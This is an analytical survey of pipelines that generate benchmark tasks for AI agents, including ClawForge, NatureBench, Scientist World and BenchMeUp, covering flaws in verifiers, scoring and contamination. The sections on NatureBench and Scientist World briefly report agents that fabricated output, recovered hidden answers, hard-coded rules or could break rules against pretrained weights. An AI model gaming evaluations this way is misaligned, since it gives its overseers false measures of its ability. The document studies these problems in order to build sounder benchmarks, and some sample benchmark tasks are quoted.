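A second experiment varied when the instruction, rather than the verifier, was written. *Recursive Synthesis for Long-Horizon Terminal Tasks* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2026) makes tasks longer by extending an existing solution and then adapting the other parts to it. Over three rounds, an average of 65.9% of candidates passed validation when the solution and environment were written before the instruction, compared with 41.8% when the instruction was written first. When each round built on the tasks from the previous one, the rates were 74.1% and 55.0%. The samples were small, but the result suggests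 that FACET might benefit from writing its instruction later.

Both experiments mostly measure whether the solution passes the verifier. A model given the finished files can easily write tests that those files pass, even if the files are not what the instruction asked for. Li and colleagues therefore distinguish "oracle validity", which means that the reference solution passes, from "contract validity", which means that the task is not underspecified. FACET's verifier model reads the instruction, and its guidelines favor checking behavior over exact commands. But the order experiment does not report how often the verifiers met the condition of contract validity.

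### ClawForge: one template, many tasks

*ClawForge* (Lai, Xia and colleagues, May 2026) avoids most of this coordination between models. It defines 17 scenarios, such as resuming interrupted work or replacing an outdated task. Each has a template with slots for details such as the city, time zone, recipient and due date. A program fills the slots and uses the same values to generate five parts together: the instruction, the initial state, a list of reference commands, the checks and the metadata.

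The agent works in a simulated office where it can read and change a task board, calendar, email, messages and files. It issues one command at a time, up to 25. The verifier checks the resulting state and recorded effects, such as a sent email, so the agent does not need to follow the reference commands.

Many of the benchmark's tasks start from partly completed work, which sometimes contains mistakes. In task 261, for example, a next step for a software release is out of date.

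| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Instruction | Something in the Seattle release setup is wrong. Check whether the next step is stale, replace it with the correct version, and leave the next step and the sync (a meeting) correctly set |
| Initial state | The board holds a low-priority task, "Existing Seattle release follow-up". There is no replacement task and no sync |
| Reference commands | List the pending tasks and look at the calendar. Mark the old task as complete, add "Seattle release replacement next step" with high priority, and add "Seattle replacement release sync" to the calendar |
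| Checks | The agent has retired the old task and created both the new task and the calendar event |
| Metadata | Scenario: wrong-state replacement. Main ability: state repair |

An agent fails if it adds the new task without removing the old one, which leaves two conflicting next steps on the board, or if it removes the old task without adding the new one, which leaves none. Lai and colleagues report that agents usually failed by stopping halfway. The best of seven models passed only 17.4% of the tasks in this scenario, and three passed none.

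The task is also ambiguous, because the instruction does not define what makes a next step stale or specify what the correct version would contain. The reference solution marks the old task as complete, although nobody has done the work, and a careful agent might prefer to delete or edit it. In a sibling task about Paris, one check requires at least one completed task, so an agent that removed the stale entry in another way could fail. Poor judgment about stale work therefore may not fully explain the low score.

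### Consistent parts with a missing requirement

In the Release Gate scenario, the seven models passed between 3% and 17% of the tasks. In the published example, the agent is told to "confirm the current model", review the board and calendar, and then update a file, the next step and the sync. The reference solution does all this and also switches the system to `anthropic/claude-3-7-sonnet-latest`, and the verifier checks that setting. Lai and colleagues describe the requirement as one of the task's "hidden constraints". The task is underspecified, because the instruction doesn't include a switch and the example lists no file or message that names the required model.

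The problem is easy to avoid. In another scenario, Release Recovery Runbook, the agent also has to change the model, but the instruction gives the new model's name. The Release Gate template passes the name to the reference commands and the checks but not to the instruction. Filling every part from the same values prevents contradictions between them, but it does not ensure that the instruction includes everything an agent needs.

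The wording can also mislead. A task about Austin asks the agent to "leave the next step on the board" and "keep the daily check scheduled". The checks require the agent to create both the step and the scheduled check, but similar wording in other tasks means the agent must leave existing items unchanged.

These faults lower the scores, but probably not by much. The published percentages imply that Release Gate has 30 of the benchmark's 362 tasks. Removing those tasks would raise the best score from 45.3% to about 47.9%.

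Claude Opus 4.6 achieved that best score of 45.3%, which counts only tasks that passed every required check. The other models ranged from 35.9% for Kimi K2.5 to 42.3% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. GPT-5.3-Codex was fourth at 40.6% but led on partial credit, a weighted average over the checks, with 0.82 to Opus's 0.79. No newer scores appear to be public, and the project page, aiming-lab's *ClawForge*, describes the results as a snapshot and "not a live leaderboard". All seven models are older than Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, so the scores are weak evidence of what current models can do.

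### What a low pass rate shows

FACET's tasks have low pass rates too. DeepSeek-V4-Pro passed 20.9% of the completed runs in the full set. On a sample of 100 tasks with three attempts each, it passed 27% of attempts and solved 35% of tasks at least once. With the same agent program, it passed 57% of attempts on TerminalWorld and 80% on TMax, another generated set. Shi and colleagues take this as evidence that FACET's tasks are hard. *Meta-Task*, which has an agent build each task inside a live container, makes the same argument from a pass rate of 35.6%.

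But a faulty task also has a low pass rate. FACET's tasks have an average of 22.8 checks, and an attempt must satisfy all of them to pass. Across all completed runs, DeepSeek satisfied 89.4% of the checks, and 54% of its failed attempts missed only one or two. If all these near misses were correct work, its success rate would be about 64% instead of 21%.

Even a small share of unfair checks could have a large effect. Suppose a perfect agent fails only when a check requires something unstated, and a share *u* of all checks, scattered at random, do so. Its expected pass rate on a task with 22.8 checks is then roughly

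$$
(1-u)^{22.8}
$$

If 1% of the checks were unfair, a perfect agent would pass about 80% of the tasks, and if 5% were unfair, it would pass 31%, close to DeepSeek's result on the sample.

Shi and colleagues favor the explanation that agents lose track of some requirements in long requests. When they inspected near misses, they often found the main work finished but a field value wrong or a secondary file missing. Success also tended to fall as instructions got longer, which fits this explanation. However, longer instructions came with more checks, so there were more chances for one to be unfair. A field value may also be marked wrong only because it differs from the reference solution, as with the over-strict tests in SWE-Bench Pro.

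Even if the verifiers are fair, "long" tasks may need few turns, where a turn is one batch of commands followed by a look at the output. Huang and colleagues measured how many turns a task needs by telling two models the maximum number and finding the smallest limit at which either model passed. Across FACET and three other generated sets, 94% of the solved tasks needed no more than three turns. Without a limit, successful attempts on FACET's tasks averaged almost 12 turns. Most of the solved tasks thus required a lot of work but few discoveries along the way. The measurement excludes tasks that neither model solved, which may need more turns.

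### Telling a hard task from a strict verifier

Comparing each missed check with the instruction and the files would show most directly whether the agent missed a requirement given there or the verifier unfairly tested for one that appears only in the reference solution. Shi and colleagues do not report how many near misses fell into each group. *ClawArena-Team* (2026), a benchmark for agents that direct other agents, includes this step in its pipeline. A scenario is accepted only when every failure in a trial run has been classed as a real difficulty, not as a "false-kill" caused by fragile text matching or an unnecessary fixed order.

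Some of this comparison is easy to automate. Huang and colleagues require every name that a check relies on, such as a path, port or account, to appear word for word in the instruction. A simple text search could have flagged the model name in Release Gate, but not vaguer gaps such as the meaning of "stale".

Builders can also test the verifier on a correct solution that the verifier's author did not see. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) had models write verifiers from the task and its environment alone, then tested them on attempts of known quality. On 33 tasks from Terminal-Bench, the verifiers from its best method passed only 45% of the reference solutions. Across all its tests, generated verifiers erred mainly by rejecting correct work, while the official ones more often accepted wrong work. FACET accepts a task only if the verifier passes the task's reference solution. Whether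 its verifiers would pass a different correct solution is unknown, and a second solution from an independent programmer would test that.

The pattern of failures is weaker evidence of whether a task is hard or its checks are faulty. A check may be faulty if it rejects the same answer from several unrelated models, while different mistakes make it more likely that the task is hard. How close the failed attempts came to passing also matters. In the first round of Li and colleagues' experiment, 86.4% of failed attempts satisfied at least three-quarters of the checks. By round 15, only 1.2% did, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro solved 2.5% of the tasks in four attempts. One or two overly strict checks cannot explain failures that far from passing, although a broken environment could. FACET's near misses could much more easily be due to overly strict checks.

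The strongest test is to repair suspect tasks and run the models again. Terminal-Bench's release notes for version 2.1 (2026) describe repairs to 28 of its 89 tasks. Some tasks had instructions that didn't match their tests. For example, one asked for a PostgreSQL query, but its tests expected the output of Spark SQL. Nine tasks depended on outside software that had changed since release, and eight had time or computing resource limits that were too tight for at least one valid approach. After the repairs, every task had at least one successful attempt, including several that no agent had solved before. The largest gain for any agent was 12.1 points.

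People wrote those tasks, so generated tasks are not the only ones with strict or outdated verifiers. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Linderman and Re) examined the same repairs with 19 agents and found that the rankings hardly changed (Spearman correlation 0.958). Terminal-Bench's maintainers now treat fixing such faults as routine maintenance. The notes for Terminal-Bench 4.0 list another 19 repaired tasks and describe a numbering system in which one kind of update covers corrected verifiers. After such an update, maintainers regrade old attempts instead of rerunning the agents.

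### Few templates or many scenarios

ClawForge is easier to repair than FACET. Adding the model's name to the Release Gate template corrects 30 tasks at once, and a reviewer can read all 17 templates in a day or so. FACET has 6,078 tasks, each with its own verifier, and finding a fault in one gives little help in finding faults in the others.

In return, FACET covers a much wider range of tasks than ClawForge. Its source skills fall into 34 categories, from databases to video captions, and its tasks are spread almost evenly over nine broad families. ClawForge's 362 tasks repeat 17 workflows with different cities, dates and recipients, and Lai and colleagues say that having to define templates by hand is an obstacle to adding more.

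The repetition affects how much a difference in scores means. Claude Opus 4.6 passed 164 tasks and GPT-5.4 passed 148. In one scenario, Interrupted Workflow Resume, the agent has to finish a half-done release without recreating the parts that exist. Opus passed 90% of the 30 tasks in this scenario and GPT-5.4 passed 43%, which accounts for 14 of the 16 tasks that separate the models overall. According to Lai and colleagues, success there depends largely on whether a model looks at the existing work before it acts, so nearly all of Opus's lead comes from repeated tests of one habit. If a different scenario had taken its place among the 17, the two models might have tied.

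The program can generate new tasks with almost no effort, and the public repository already holds 1,616. New tasks can use different slot values, so memorizing the answer for Seattle doesn't help with them. But the templates are also public, as is a set of training tasks, so a model can learn the steps for Seattle and repeat them for Paris. Keeping some templates private would protect against that. FACET's tasks share no fixed set of workflows, so a model would gain less from memorizing any one of them, but FACET's builders have to rerun the whole pipeline to replace them.

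## Research tasks made from published papers: NatureGym and Scientist World

FACET and ClawForge invent their tasks, so a low score on them is hard to interpret without knowing what a competent person would achieve. A published paper can supply that comparison. It describes a problem, often with public data and a way to measure success, and gives the score that scientists reached. A pipeline can then test whether an agent can beat that score.

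The paper also explains the method that produced the score. If the task includes that explanation, an agent can copy the method, and the task tests reproduction rather than research. The pipeline has to give the agent the problem without the answer, but papers and their code rarely separate the two. For example, the prepared data may contain the method's output, and the scoring program may depend on the method's code.

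### Splitting a paper in two

*How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (Fei, Liu et al., 2026) separates a paper into seven fields: premise, tension, motivation, method, experiment, key claims and conclusion. The agent sees only the premise, which summarizes earlier work, and the tension, which describes what that work left unresolved. The key claims and the conclusion serve as a hidden reference. The paper makes 100 tasks from 5,878 papers this way. But 70 of the tasks lead to a qualitative finding instead of a number, so no program can score them, and a judge agent has to assess how the work was done.

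NatureGym, a pipeline released in June 2026, accepts only papers with a number to beat. Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *NatureBench*, used it to build a benchmark of 90 tasks from journals in the Nature family. Its intermediate representation has five fields, written *T* = (*A*, *D*, *M*, *S*, *B*). One task comes from a 2022 paper on predicting the products of chemical reactions, and its record would look roughly like this:

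| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| *A*, core algorithm | LocalTransform, a neural network that predicts how bonds change by choosing among reaction templates |
| *D*, dataset | USPTO-480k, a collection of several hundred thousand reactions |
| *M*, metric | Share of reactions for which the model's first prediction is exactly right |
| *S*, best published score | 90.8% |
| *B*, baseline (optional) | 88.7%, from a model that treats molecules as strings of text |

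An agent starts the record when it first reads the paper, and later stages correct the record. The agent that builds the task can then work from it without rereading the paper.

The finished task must include *D* and *M* but no trace of *A*. An agent compares the paper, the code and the downloaded data to decide whether a solver would need each file regardless of method. It keeps raw inputs and any data preparation that competing methods share, and removes the paper's own preprocessing, intermediate files and outputs. In the chemistry task, it would keep the reactions but remove any templates that LocalTransform had extracted from them.

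### From 5,500 papers to 160 packages

| Step | Papers left |
|---|---|
| Collect papers from ten journals, 2022 to 2025 | About 5,500 |
| Keep research articles | About 2,500 |
| Apply the three filters | About 200 |
| Download and verify the data | About 180 |
| Build and check the task package | About 160 |
| Have agents attempt the tasks | 90 |

The first filter requires a machine-learning task at the center of the paper, which excludes laboratory studies, pure theory and papers that use machine learning only as a tool. The second requires the paper to claim the best result so far on a measure of quality that a program can compute without human judgment. The third requires the version of the data that the authors used to be public, complete and no larger than 50 GB. Another agent then rereads each paper that passed and looks for reasons to reject it.

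These filters affect what the benchmark can show about agents. Wang and colleagues found that 45.5% of successful attempts turned the scientific problem into a familiar prediction exercise, and they take this as a sign that agents rarely invent anything. But the filters select problems that scientists had already put in a form suited to machine learning, and most of the tasks have fixed correct answers, so agents have little reason to try anything else.

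Each package has a folder that the agent can read, with the task description and input data, and a hidden folder with the evaluator and the correct answers. NatureGym runs 36 automated checks on each package. Some test whether all the parts exist and agree with one another, whether any file reveals the method or the paper's identity, and whether the task follows the benchmark's design rules. The rest run the package to confirm that a simple solver can get through the whole evaluation, that the correct answers score close to perfect, and that malformed submissions fail cleanly. An agent repairs whatever fails and repeats the relevant checks.

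Submitting the correct answers, like running a reference solution, shows that the evaluator can recognize success, but not that any method can reach the published score from the files provided.

People confirm any critical decision that the filtering review overturns and inspect datasets that needed extensive correction. They also handle whatever the building agent flags as uncertain and any fault that automatic repair cannot fix.

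### What happened when agents tried the tasks

About 160 packages passed these checks, and Wang and colleagues then removed 70 of them. They first had Claude Opus 4.6 attempt every task and examined each score alongside the agent's actions. In some tasks, the test inputs revealed the answer. In others, the agent could calculate the target exactly from the inputs, which left nothing to learn. Other tasks had metrics that rewarded shortcuts, evaluators that did not match the instructions, broken software or missing data. The totals imply that this first round removed about 25 tasks.

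In the second round, they gave Claude Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro each task's source paper and told them to reproduce its method. If an agent follows the paper faithfully and still scores far below the published result, the package may lack something the method needs, or the published score may come from different data. People reviewed the results, dropped 45 tasks and made small repairs to 17. So nearly half of the roughly 135 tasks in this round had a fault that the earlier checks had missed.

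Scores are relative to the published result. For a metric with value *m*, the gap is

$$
g = d\,\frac{m - m_{\text{SOTA}}}{|m_{\text{SOTA}}|}
$$

where *m*<sub>SOTA</sub> is the best published score and *d* is 1 if higher values are better and −1 if lower values are. On the chemistry task, DeepSeek-V4-Pro predicted 58.53% of the products correctly, so *g* = (58.53 − 90.8) / 90.8 = −0.355. A task with several datasets gets the average of their gaps.

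When given the paper, Opus came within 5% of the published score, or exceeded it, on 30 of the final 90 tasks, and DeepSeek did so on 21. Both succeeded on 16, where the median gap was −0.0026. Wang and colleagues say this confirms that the published scores are well calibrated, but they selected those 16 tasks for having no gap below −0.05, which weakens the evidence. On 55 tasks neither model reproduced the result. Wang and colleagues attribute most of these failures to the four-hour limit and to simplified versions of the method. That is plausible, since many of the original methods need long training, but it means nobody has shown that the published method can reach the published score from those 55 packages.

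### Shortcuts and memory of the paper

During a run, the agent can submit predictions as often as it likes and see its exact score on the test data each time. In one genomics task, GPT-5.5 submitted 258 times and did best on the 220th attempt. Wang and colleagues reviewed the tasks most at risk and concluded that frequent submission was nearly always honest iteration. But even honest iteration inflates the result, because the best of many scores is partly luck. If an agent made 200 unrelated submissions, each with a true accuracy of 90%, on a test of 1,000 items, the best would score about 92.6% by chance, which is a gap of 0.03 over a published score of 90%. Real submissions resemble one another, so the effect would be smaller, but it could still raise a score from just below the published result to level with it.

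After each run, Claude Sonnet 4.6 checks the logs for fabricated output, recovered answers, hand-written rules in place of learning, and other shortcuts. It rejected 13 of GPT-5.5's submissions and none from the two Claude Opus models. The same company makes the judge and the Opus models, and Wang and colleagues don't give an error rate for the judge. A second judge from another company would help show whether the difference is real.

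They also report no test of whether models can recall the source papers. They turn off web search, remove the paper's identity from the files and use papers from 2022 or later, but any of these papers may still be in a model's training data. The model might recognize a dataset from its structure and recall which method worked. A first check would be to compare scores on papers from before and after each model's training cut-off, as SWE-rebench's builders did with GitHub issues.

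Two results suggest that remembering the papers helped these agents only to a limited extent. Opus came within 5% of the published score on 41 tasks without the paper, but on only 30 when told to follow it, because reproducing the method faithfully often took more computing time than the agent had. Agents that chose the same broad type of method as the paper matched its score in 37.7% of runs, compared with 29.6% for the others. Memory could still have helped agents working without the paper, since they were free to simplify an idea they remembered.

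### Scientist World: nine passes without a person

*Grow a Research World for AI-Scientists* (Lu, Konan and Liu, 2026) describes Scientist World, a pipeline released in November 2026 that creates tasks without human involvement. It produced 1,000 "environments", each a complete task with its own instructions, scoring, files and software.

They began with 124,816 AI papers posted between January 2025 and March 2026. A language model read the opening of each and rated its quality from 0 to 100. Of the 33,393 papers rated 75 or higher, 21,354 went through a longer analysis, and 8,987 of those proposed a method that looked feasible to reproduce. The pipeline ranked these by

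$$
u=\sqrt{\frac{q}{10}\left(1-\frac{r}{10}\right)}
$$

where *q* is quality and *r* is the difficulty of reproduction, both from 0 to 10. A good paper that is fairly easy to reproduce (*q* = 8, *r* = 4) gets 0.69, while a better but much harder one (*q* = 9, *r* = 8) gets 0.42. The pipeline then chose 1,000 papers with a balance of topics. This ranking favors cheap experiments, and the median build used only 0.4 hours of GPU time.

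Agents in four roles build each task in nine passes over a shared folder. The underlying model changes between passes, so that one model's blind spots don't affect the whole build.

| Role | Passes | Job |
|---|---|---|
| Reproducer | 3 | Implements the paper's method and runs it until the results support the central claim |
| Designer | 3 | Writes the problem statement and rules, and divides the evaluation into a visible and a hidden half |
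| Packager | 1 | Makes sure that a fresh copy can download its data, install its software and run |
| Verifier | 2 | Audits the code, logs, scores and task rules |

Each builder states how far the task has progressed, and the next builder checks that claim. If the evidence doesn't support the claim, the work returns to an earlier pass.

The pipeline separates the problem from the method by keeping the reproduced method in its own folder, which the scoring code is not allowed to use. In "improve" mode, the agent gets the reproduced method and tries to make it better. In "innovate" mode, the agent gets an empty folder and must design its own method.

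Lu and colleagues illustrate this with a paper on transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models. Transformers normally use a step called normalization, which rescales their internal values at each layer to keep training stable. The paper replaces normalization with a simple adjustable function called Dynamic Tanh. The builders shrank the experiment to a small image classifier and 50 categories of images. A verifier then found that the scoring code loaded the trained Dynamic Tanh model, which would have revealed the method to an agent in innovate mode and broken the scoring for any other method. The verifier rewrote the code to score a file of predictions from any source.

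The example also shows how hard the separation is. The problem statement never mentions Dynamic Tanh, but its question is whether a transformer can train well with its normalization "removed or replaced". Part of the paper's contribution was to show that this is possible, so the question points toward the answer. A model trained on the paper might also recall Dynamic Tanh at once. Lu and colleagues describe which files an agent can see in innovate mode, but report no test for memorization and no block on web search.

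### Scoring against the reproduced method

An agent develops its method on the visible half of the evaluation. The pipeline then locks the method and scores it on the hidden half. Overfitting was uncommon: gains on the visible half became losses on the hidden half in 8% of attempts in improve mode and 5% in innovate mode. The leaderboard averages the two halves, so half of each published score comes from data the agent could tune against.

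Scoring on the hidden half can't detect every kind of cheating. The rules for the transformer task forbid pretrained weights and extra data, but the scoring code checks only predictions, so an agent that used a pretrained model would do well on both halves. In NatureBench, a judge reads the logs for such violations and cancels the score if it finds one. Lu and colleagues also had a judge rate how honestly each gain was measured, but they describe no step for disqualifying attempts that break the rules.

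They call their score Frontier-Normalized Improvement (FNI). For each metric *c*, let *δ<sub>c</sub>* be the improvement over the reproduced method, with the sign reversed if lower values are better. Then

$$
\text{FNI}=100\sum_c \frac{w_c\,\delta_c}{\sigma_c\,b}
$$

The scale comes from a fixed reference group of models that attempted the same task. Using the standard deviation of their improvements on each metric, *σ<sub>c</sub>*, allows metrics with different units to be added together. The weight *w<sub>c</sub>* depends on how important the builders considered the metric and how well it separated the reference models. Finally, *b* sets the group's average absolute score to 100.

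With a single metric, *σ<sub>c</sub>* cancels out of the formula. If four reference models change accuracy by +3, +1, +2 and −2 percentage points, the average size of the change is 2 points, and their scores are 150, 50, 100 and −100. Changes a tenth as large would give the same scores. FNI can therefore rank models across very different tasks, but a score of 100 could mean a major advance or a trivial one.

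### What approval by other agents can establish

Lu and colleagues report four quality figures for the 1,000 tasks. One is that in 99% of tasks, the reproduced method's scores were within what they call a small margin of the published ones, but they don't give the margin's size. The only tolerance they specify is a wide one, in the program that validates each task. The program rejects a main score that has the wrong sign, differs from the published one by a factor of two or more, or, for a metric with a fixed range such as accuracy, is off by 0.3 or more. If a paper reported 85% accuracy, a reproduction with 60% would pass.

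In 82% of the tasks, the reproduced method beat the paper's simpler baselines. The other 18% include papers with no baseline that the builders could implement. For those tasks, there is no evidence that the reproduced method is better than a simple one, so beating the reproduced method may not mean much.

In 37% of the tasks, a later builder rejected earlier work and sent it back, for a total of 573 reversions. The checks clearly caught faults, but the number caught doesn't measure how many remain, and a high number could result from either careful checking or poor building.

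A verifier approved 100% of the tasks, but approval was a condition of release, so the figure gives no information about quality. Lu and colleagues don't say how many builds failed. The verifier is also instructed to keep the previous builder's assessment unless it finds genuine problems, and to repair any problems itself. The second verifier can check the first one's repairs, but only the validation program checks the second verifier's repairs.

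Approval is good evidence for what an agent can test by running code, such as whether a fresh copy installs or whether the scoring code works without the method. It is weaker evidence for matters of judgment, such as whether the small experiment still tests the paper's claim or whether the problem statement gives away the method. Different models can share a misunderstanding, especially when they read the same notes. A human review of even 50 randomly chosen tasks would give a first estimate of the error rate.

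NatureGym's calibration is a reason to expect faults in Scientist World's tasks. NatureGym's packages had also passed automated checks and agent reviews, with people handling the difficult cases, but 44% were eliminated after real agents attempted them. These attempts revealed faults that the earlier checks and reviews had missed. The two pipelines differ too much to apply the 44% rate to Scientist World, which starts by reproducing the method and so should expose missing data early.

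### Five tasks chosen by hand

Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026) relied on people for most of the work in *ResearchGym*. They started with 1,387 papers that leading AI conferences had singled out in 2025. GPT-5 filled in a card for each paper, with fields such as whether the code was public and how much GPU memory the experiments needed. The researchers checked 100 of the cards by hand. Filters based on the cards left 90 papers, which people studied before choosing five.

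For each paper, the builders removed the published method from the code, kept the data, baselines and scoring scripts, and wrote a task description. They then put the method back and confirmed that it came close to the published scores. NatureBench lacks this full test of a reference solution for most of its tasks, and Scientist World often runs it only on a reduced experiment. People also checked that no hint of the method remained, and the builders blocked 160 web addresses where an agent could have found the paper or its code.

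This care left the benchmark with only five tasks. An agent based on GPT-5 attempted each task three times and beat the strongest baseline in one of the 15 runs. Even if the runs were independent, that result would be compatible with a true success rate anywhere from under 1% to about 32%. The one success was on explaining predictions about time series, where the agent also beat the published method. If the selectors had chosen another paper instead, the success rate might have been zero. They preferred a few varied tasks to a larger set, so manual work could produce more than five. But at 18 shortlisted papers per task, producing 90 tasks would mean studying about 1,600 papers.

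ResearchGym also offers some evidence on how much an agent gains from remembering a paper's method. In one extra run per task, the agent received a short description of the hidden idea. On a task about classifying text from materials science, it reached 83% of the published score, compared with 49% in its best run without the hint. On a reinforcement-learning task, it reached only 2% because its version of the method never produced any data. Garikaparthi and colleagues conclude that carrying out an idea was a greater obstacle than finding one. Newer models write better code, so they would probably gain more from remembering a paper.

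### Why 17.8% and 74% are not comparable

The best agent on NatureBench, Claude Opus 4.7, clearly beat the published score on 17.8% of the tasks. Lu and colleagues write that AI systems "surpass the human researchers 74% of the time". That figure is for innovate mode, and in improve mode it is 84%. The two studies measured almost entirely different things.

| | NatureBench | Scientist World |
|---|---|---|
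| Field | Biology, chemistry, physics and other sciences | AI research |
| Bar | The score printed in the paper | The score of the method as agents reproduced it |
| Experiment | The paper's own data, sometimes only part of it | Often a smaller model, less data or shorter training |
| Threshold | More than 10% better | Better by any amount |
| Result counted | The best of 12 models on 90 tasks | All attempts by 16 models on ten of the cheaper tasks |
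| Newest models | Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 | Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra |
| Original method | Hidden | Hidden for the 74%, provided for the 84% |
| Limit per attempt | 4 hours, at most one GPU | 200 turns, 30 GPU-hours |

The thresholds alone make a large difference. Opus 4.7 matched or beat the published score on 47.8% of NatureBench tasks, a criterion closer to what Lu and colleagues count as success. The 10% requirement is also impossible to meet on some tasks. In the chemistry task, an agent would need more than 99.88% accuracy to beat the published 90.8% by a tenth, and if the published accuracy were above about 91%, even a perfect score would fall short. Scientist World's threshold, by contrast, can be too easy to meet. If results vary randomly between runs, an agent whose method is exactly as good as the original will come out ahead about half the time.

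Pooling the models has the opposite effect, because weak models lower the average. On average, the 12 models on NatureBench match or beat the published score on 33% of tasks. That is the closest equivalent to the 74%, and it is about 41 points lower.

Newer models and more computing time probably explain part of that gap, and AI research may suit these models better than biology does. But the lower bar probably matters a great deal. A reproduction can fall well short of the published result and still pass validation, and a method designed for large models may lose its advantage in a small experiment. An agent that beats such a reproduction has improved on another agent's version of a human method. That is a real achievement, but it doesn't show that the agent has surpassed the researchers who published the method.

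The 74% also comes from only ten papers. All 16 models faced the same ten targets, so if seven or eight were easy to beat, the result would be close to 74% however hard the rest were. Eight of the models also appear in the NatureBench study. Separate success rates for those eight, and the size of each improvement in its original units, would show how much of the gap comes from newer models and how much from the threshold.

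## Benchmarks built from a written request: BenchMeUp

Each pipeline so far accepts only one kind of source, such as papers for NatureGym or merged fixes for SWE-rebench, and its builders designed the collecting and checking steps around that source. BenchMeUp, which Bouzenia and Pradel released in October 2026 for software-engineering research, has no fixed source or task. A researcher describes the benchmark in ordinary language, and agents find the material, build the instances and package them.

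### Search rules and a construction plan

One of the requests is for real bugs in popular, actively maintained Java projects with a substantial history. Each instance must contain the faulty program and a test that exposes the bug. A repair is correct if it makes that test pass without causing other tests to fail. The request also excludes projects already in Defects4J, a hand-curated collection of Java bugs that researchers have used for years to test repair tools.

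A language model turns the request into two intermediate representations. The search rules specify where to look, which candidates to keep and what to record about each one. They also replace vague words with conditions an agent can check.

| Wording of the request | Search rule |
|---|---|
| Popular | At least 100 GitHub stars |
| Substantial development history | At least 1,000 commits |
| Resolved bug reports | At least 20 closed bug reports |
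| Actively maintained | Activity within the last 12 months |
| Real bug | The commit appears to fix a bug, and changes both program code and tests |

The model sets these numbers once, before the four search agents start, so that they all use the same definition of "popular". The choice has a large effect on the benchmark. The finished program-repair instances have a median of 141 stars, so a threshold of 1,000 would have excluded at least half of them. The rules are in a plain file, where a researcher can see and change the numbers.

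The construction plan covers the work after a candidate is found. It divides this work into stages and lists the files each stage must produce and the results a test run must show. It also names the commands every finished instance must support, such as `build` and `run_tests`.

A second model compares the rules and the plan with the request and sends them back if they omit a requirement or leave something ambiguous. If revision doesn't solve the problem, the program returns the request to the researcher with the feedback. Bouzenia and Pradel revised their four requests up to six times, and the final versions ran from 805 to 2,381 words. A usable request is therefore closer to a detailed specification than to a casual prompt. The second model's approval doesn't show that 100 stars is a good definition of popularity, because the model checks only whether the rules fit the request.

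### One bug fix, from commit to commands

The running example comes from the Sensor Observation Service, a web service for storing and querying sensor data. According to its developer, 52°North, Belgium's environment agencies use it to publish air-quality measurements. The open-source software index Ecosyste.ms listed the project with 120 GitHub stars in autumn 2025, so it only just counts as popular under the rule.

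A search agent finds a commit in the project with the message "Fix bug with observation identifier becoming too long". It records the repository, the commit, the message and the names of the changed program and test files. Each search agent also writes a script that looks up the agent's candidates at the source. BenchMeUp runs the script in a fresh container and rejects records that don't match the source, such as a record of a commit that doesn't exist.

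A construction agent then splits the commit into two patches. One contains the new test and anything the test needs in order to compile, and the other contains the repair. This lets the agent build a version of the program that has the test but still has the bug. As before, *c*₀ and *c*₁ are the code before and after the fix. Write *t* for the test patch, *f* for the repair patch and *T*(*c*) for the statement that the exposing test passes on code *c*. The plan requires

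$$
\neg T(c_0+t)\;\wedge\;T(c_1)\;\wedge\;\neg T(c_1-f)
$$

The first two conditions are the fail-to-pass check from SWE-bench. The third is that the failure returns when the repair is removed from the fixed program, which helps rule out other explanations for the change, such as a difference between the two builds. The grading scripts must also accept the developer's repair and reject an empty patch.

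Finally, BenchMeUp gives every instance the same set of commands, although the scripts that implement them differ from project to project. To grade a submitted repair, a researcher checks out the old code, applies the test patch, builds the program and applies the submission. Then `run_tests` runs the exposing test, and `check_all` checks for new failures elsewhere.

### Results for four requests

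Bouzenia and Pradel asked for 50 instances of each of four tasks. The tasks were program repair; issue reproduction, in which a tool writes a test that demonstrates a reported problem; compiler autotuning, in which a tool looks for compiler settings that make a C program run faster; and fixing warnings from SonarQube, a program that looks for likely faults in code without running it.

| | Program repair | Issue reproduction | Compiler autotuning | SonarQube warnings | Total |
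|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates found | 176 | 206 | 60 | 197 | 639 |
| Candidates tried | 106 | 88 | 52 | 86 | 332 |
| Instances built | 50 | 50 | 50 | 48 | 198 |
| Instances packaged | 50 | 49 | 50 | 47 | 196 |
| Built instances that met all seven quality criteria | 47 | 39 | 49 | 45 | 180 |

The construction agents never tried nearly half of the candidates, mostly because the program stops once it has 50 instances. They dropped 134 of the 332 they did try, either because a candidate turned out not to fit the request or because they could not get it to work.

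Many of the dropped candidates were usable. Claude Opus 5 wrote the rules and plans and did the searching, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash built the instances. For three of the tasks, Bouzenia and Pradel also had Opus build instances from the same candidates. Opus succeeded with 40 that DeepSeek had dropped, out of 96 for those tasks. It took 9 minutes per instance, compared with 25 for DeepSeek, but cost about $10 instead of about 24 cents.

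In the main run, search and construction averaged 36 minutes of elapsed time and $0.79 in model fees per instance, with several agents working in parallel. The SonarQube benchmark used its full limit of 48 hours to produce 48 instances. Fees across all four tasks totaled about $156, or $0.87 for each instance that met all the criteria. This per-instance fee is far less than the $200 to $2,000 that AI labs pay for a task, but it excludes the researcher's time, and the labs may be buying harder tasks.

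Existing tools could run on 189 of the 196 packaged instances. RepairAgent, a program-repair agent, produced patches that passed the tests for 37 of 47 usable bugs with GPT-5 mini and for 22 with the smaller GPT-5 nano. The bugs it missed with GPT-5 mini had longer fixes (a median of 25 changed lines, compared with eight for those it solved), which suggests that the failures partly reflect real difficulty. But both models are small and far behind the best models of late 2026, which would probably solve most of these bugs.

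The request can also specify recent material. Of the 50 issue-reproduction instances, 37 come from pull requests merged in 2026. Bouzenia and Pradel did not measure contamination.

### Replay in a clean container

An agent that has spent an hour installing software may no longer have an accurate record of what it installed. For example, if it adds a missing Java library by hand but leaves that step out of the setup script, the build will work in the agent's container but fail on machines that lack the library.

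BenchMeUp therefore checks each stage by what Bouzenia and Pradel call replay, instead of relying on the agent's report that the stage is finished. It copies the files into a fresh container, runs the scripts there and compares the results with the plan. If anything fails, the agent gets the error and tries again. Each replay also repeats the checks from earlier stages, in case a later change has broken something.

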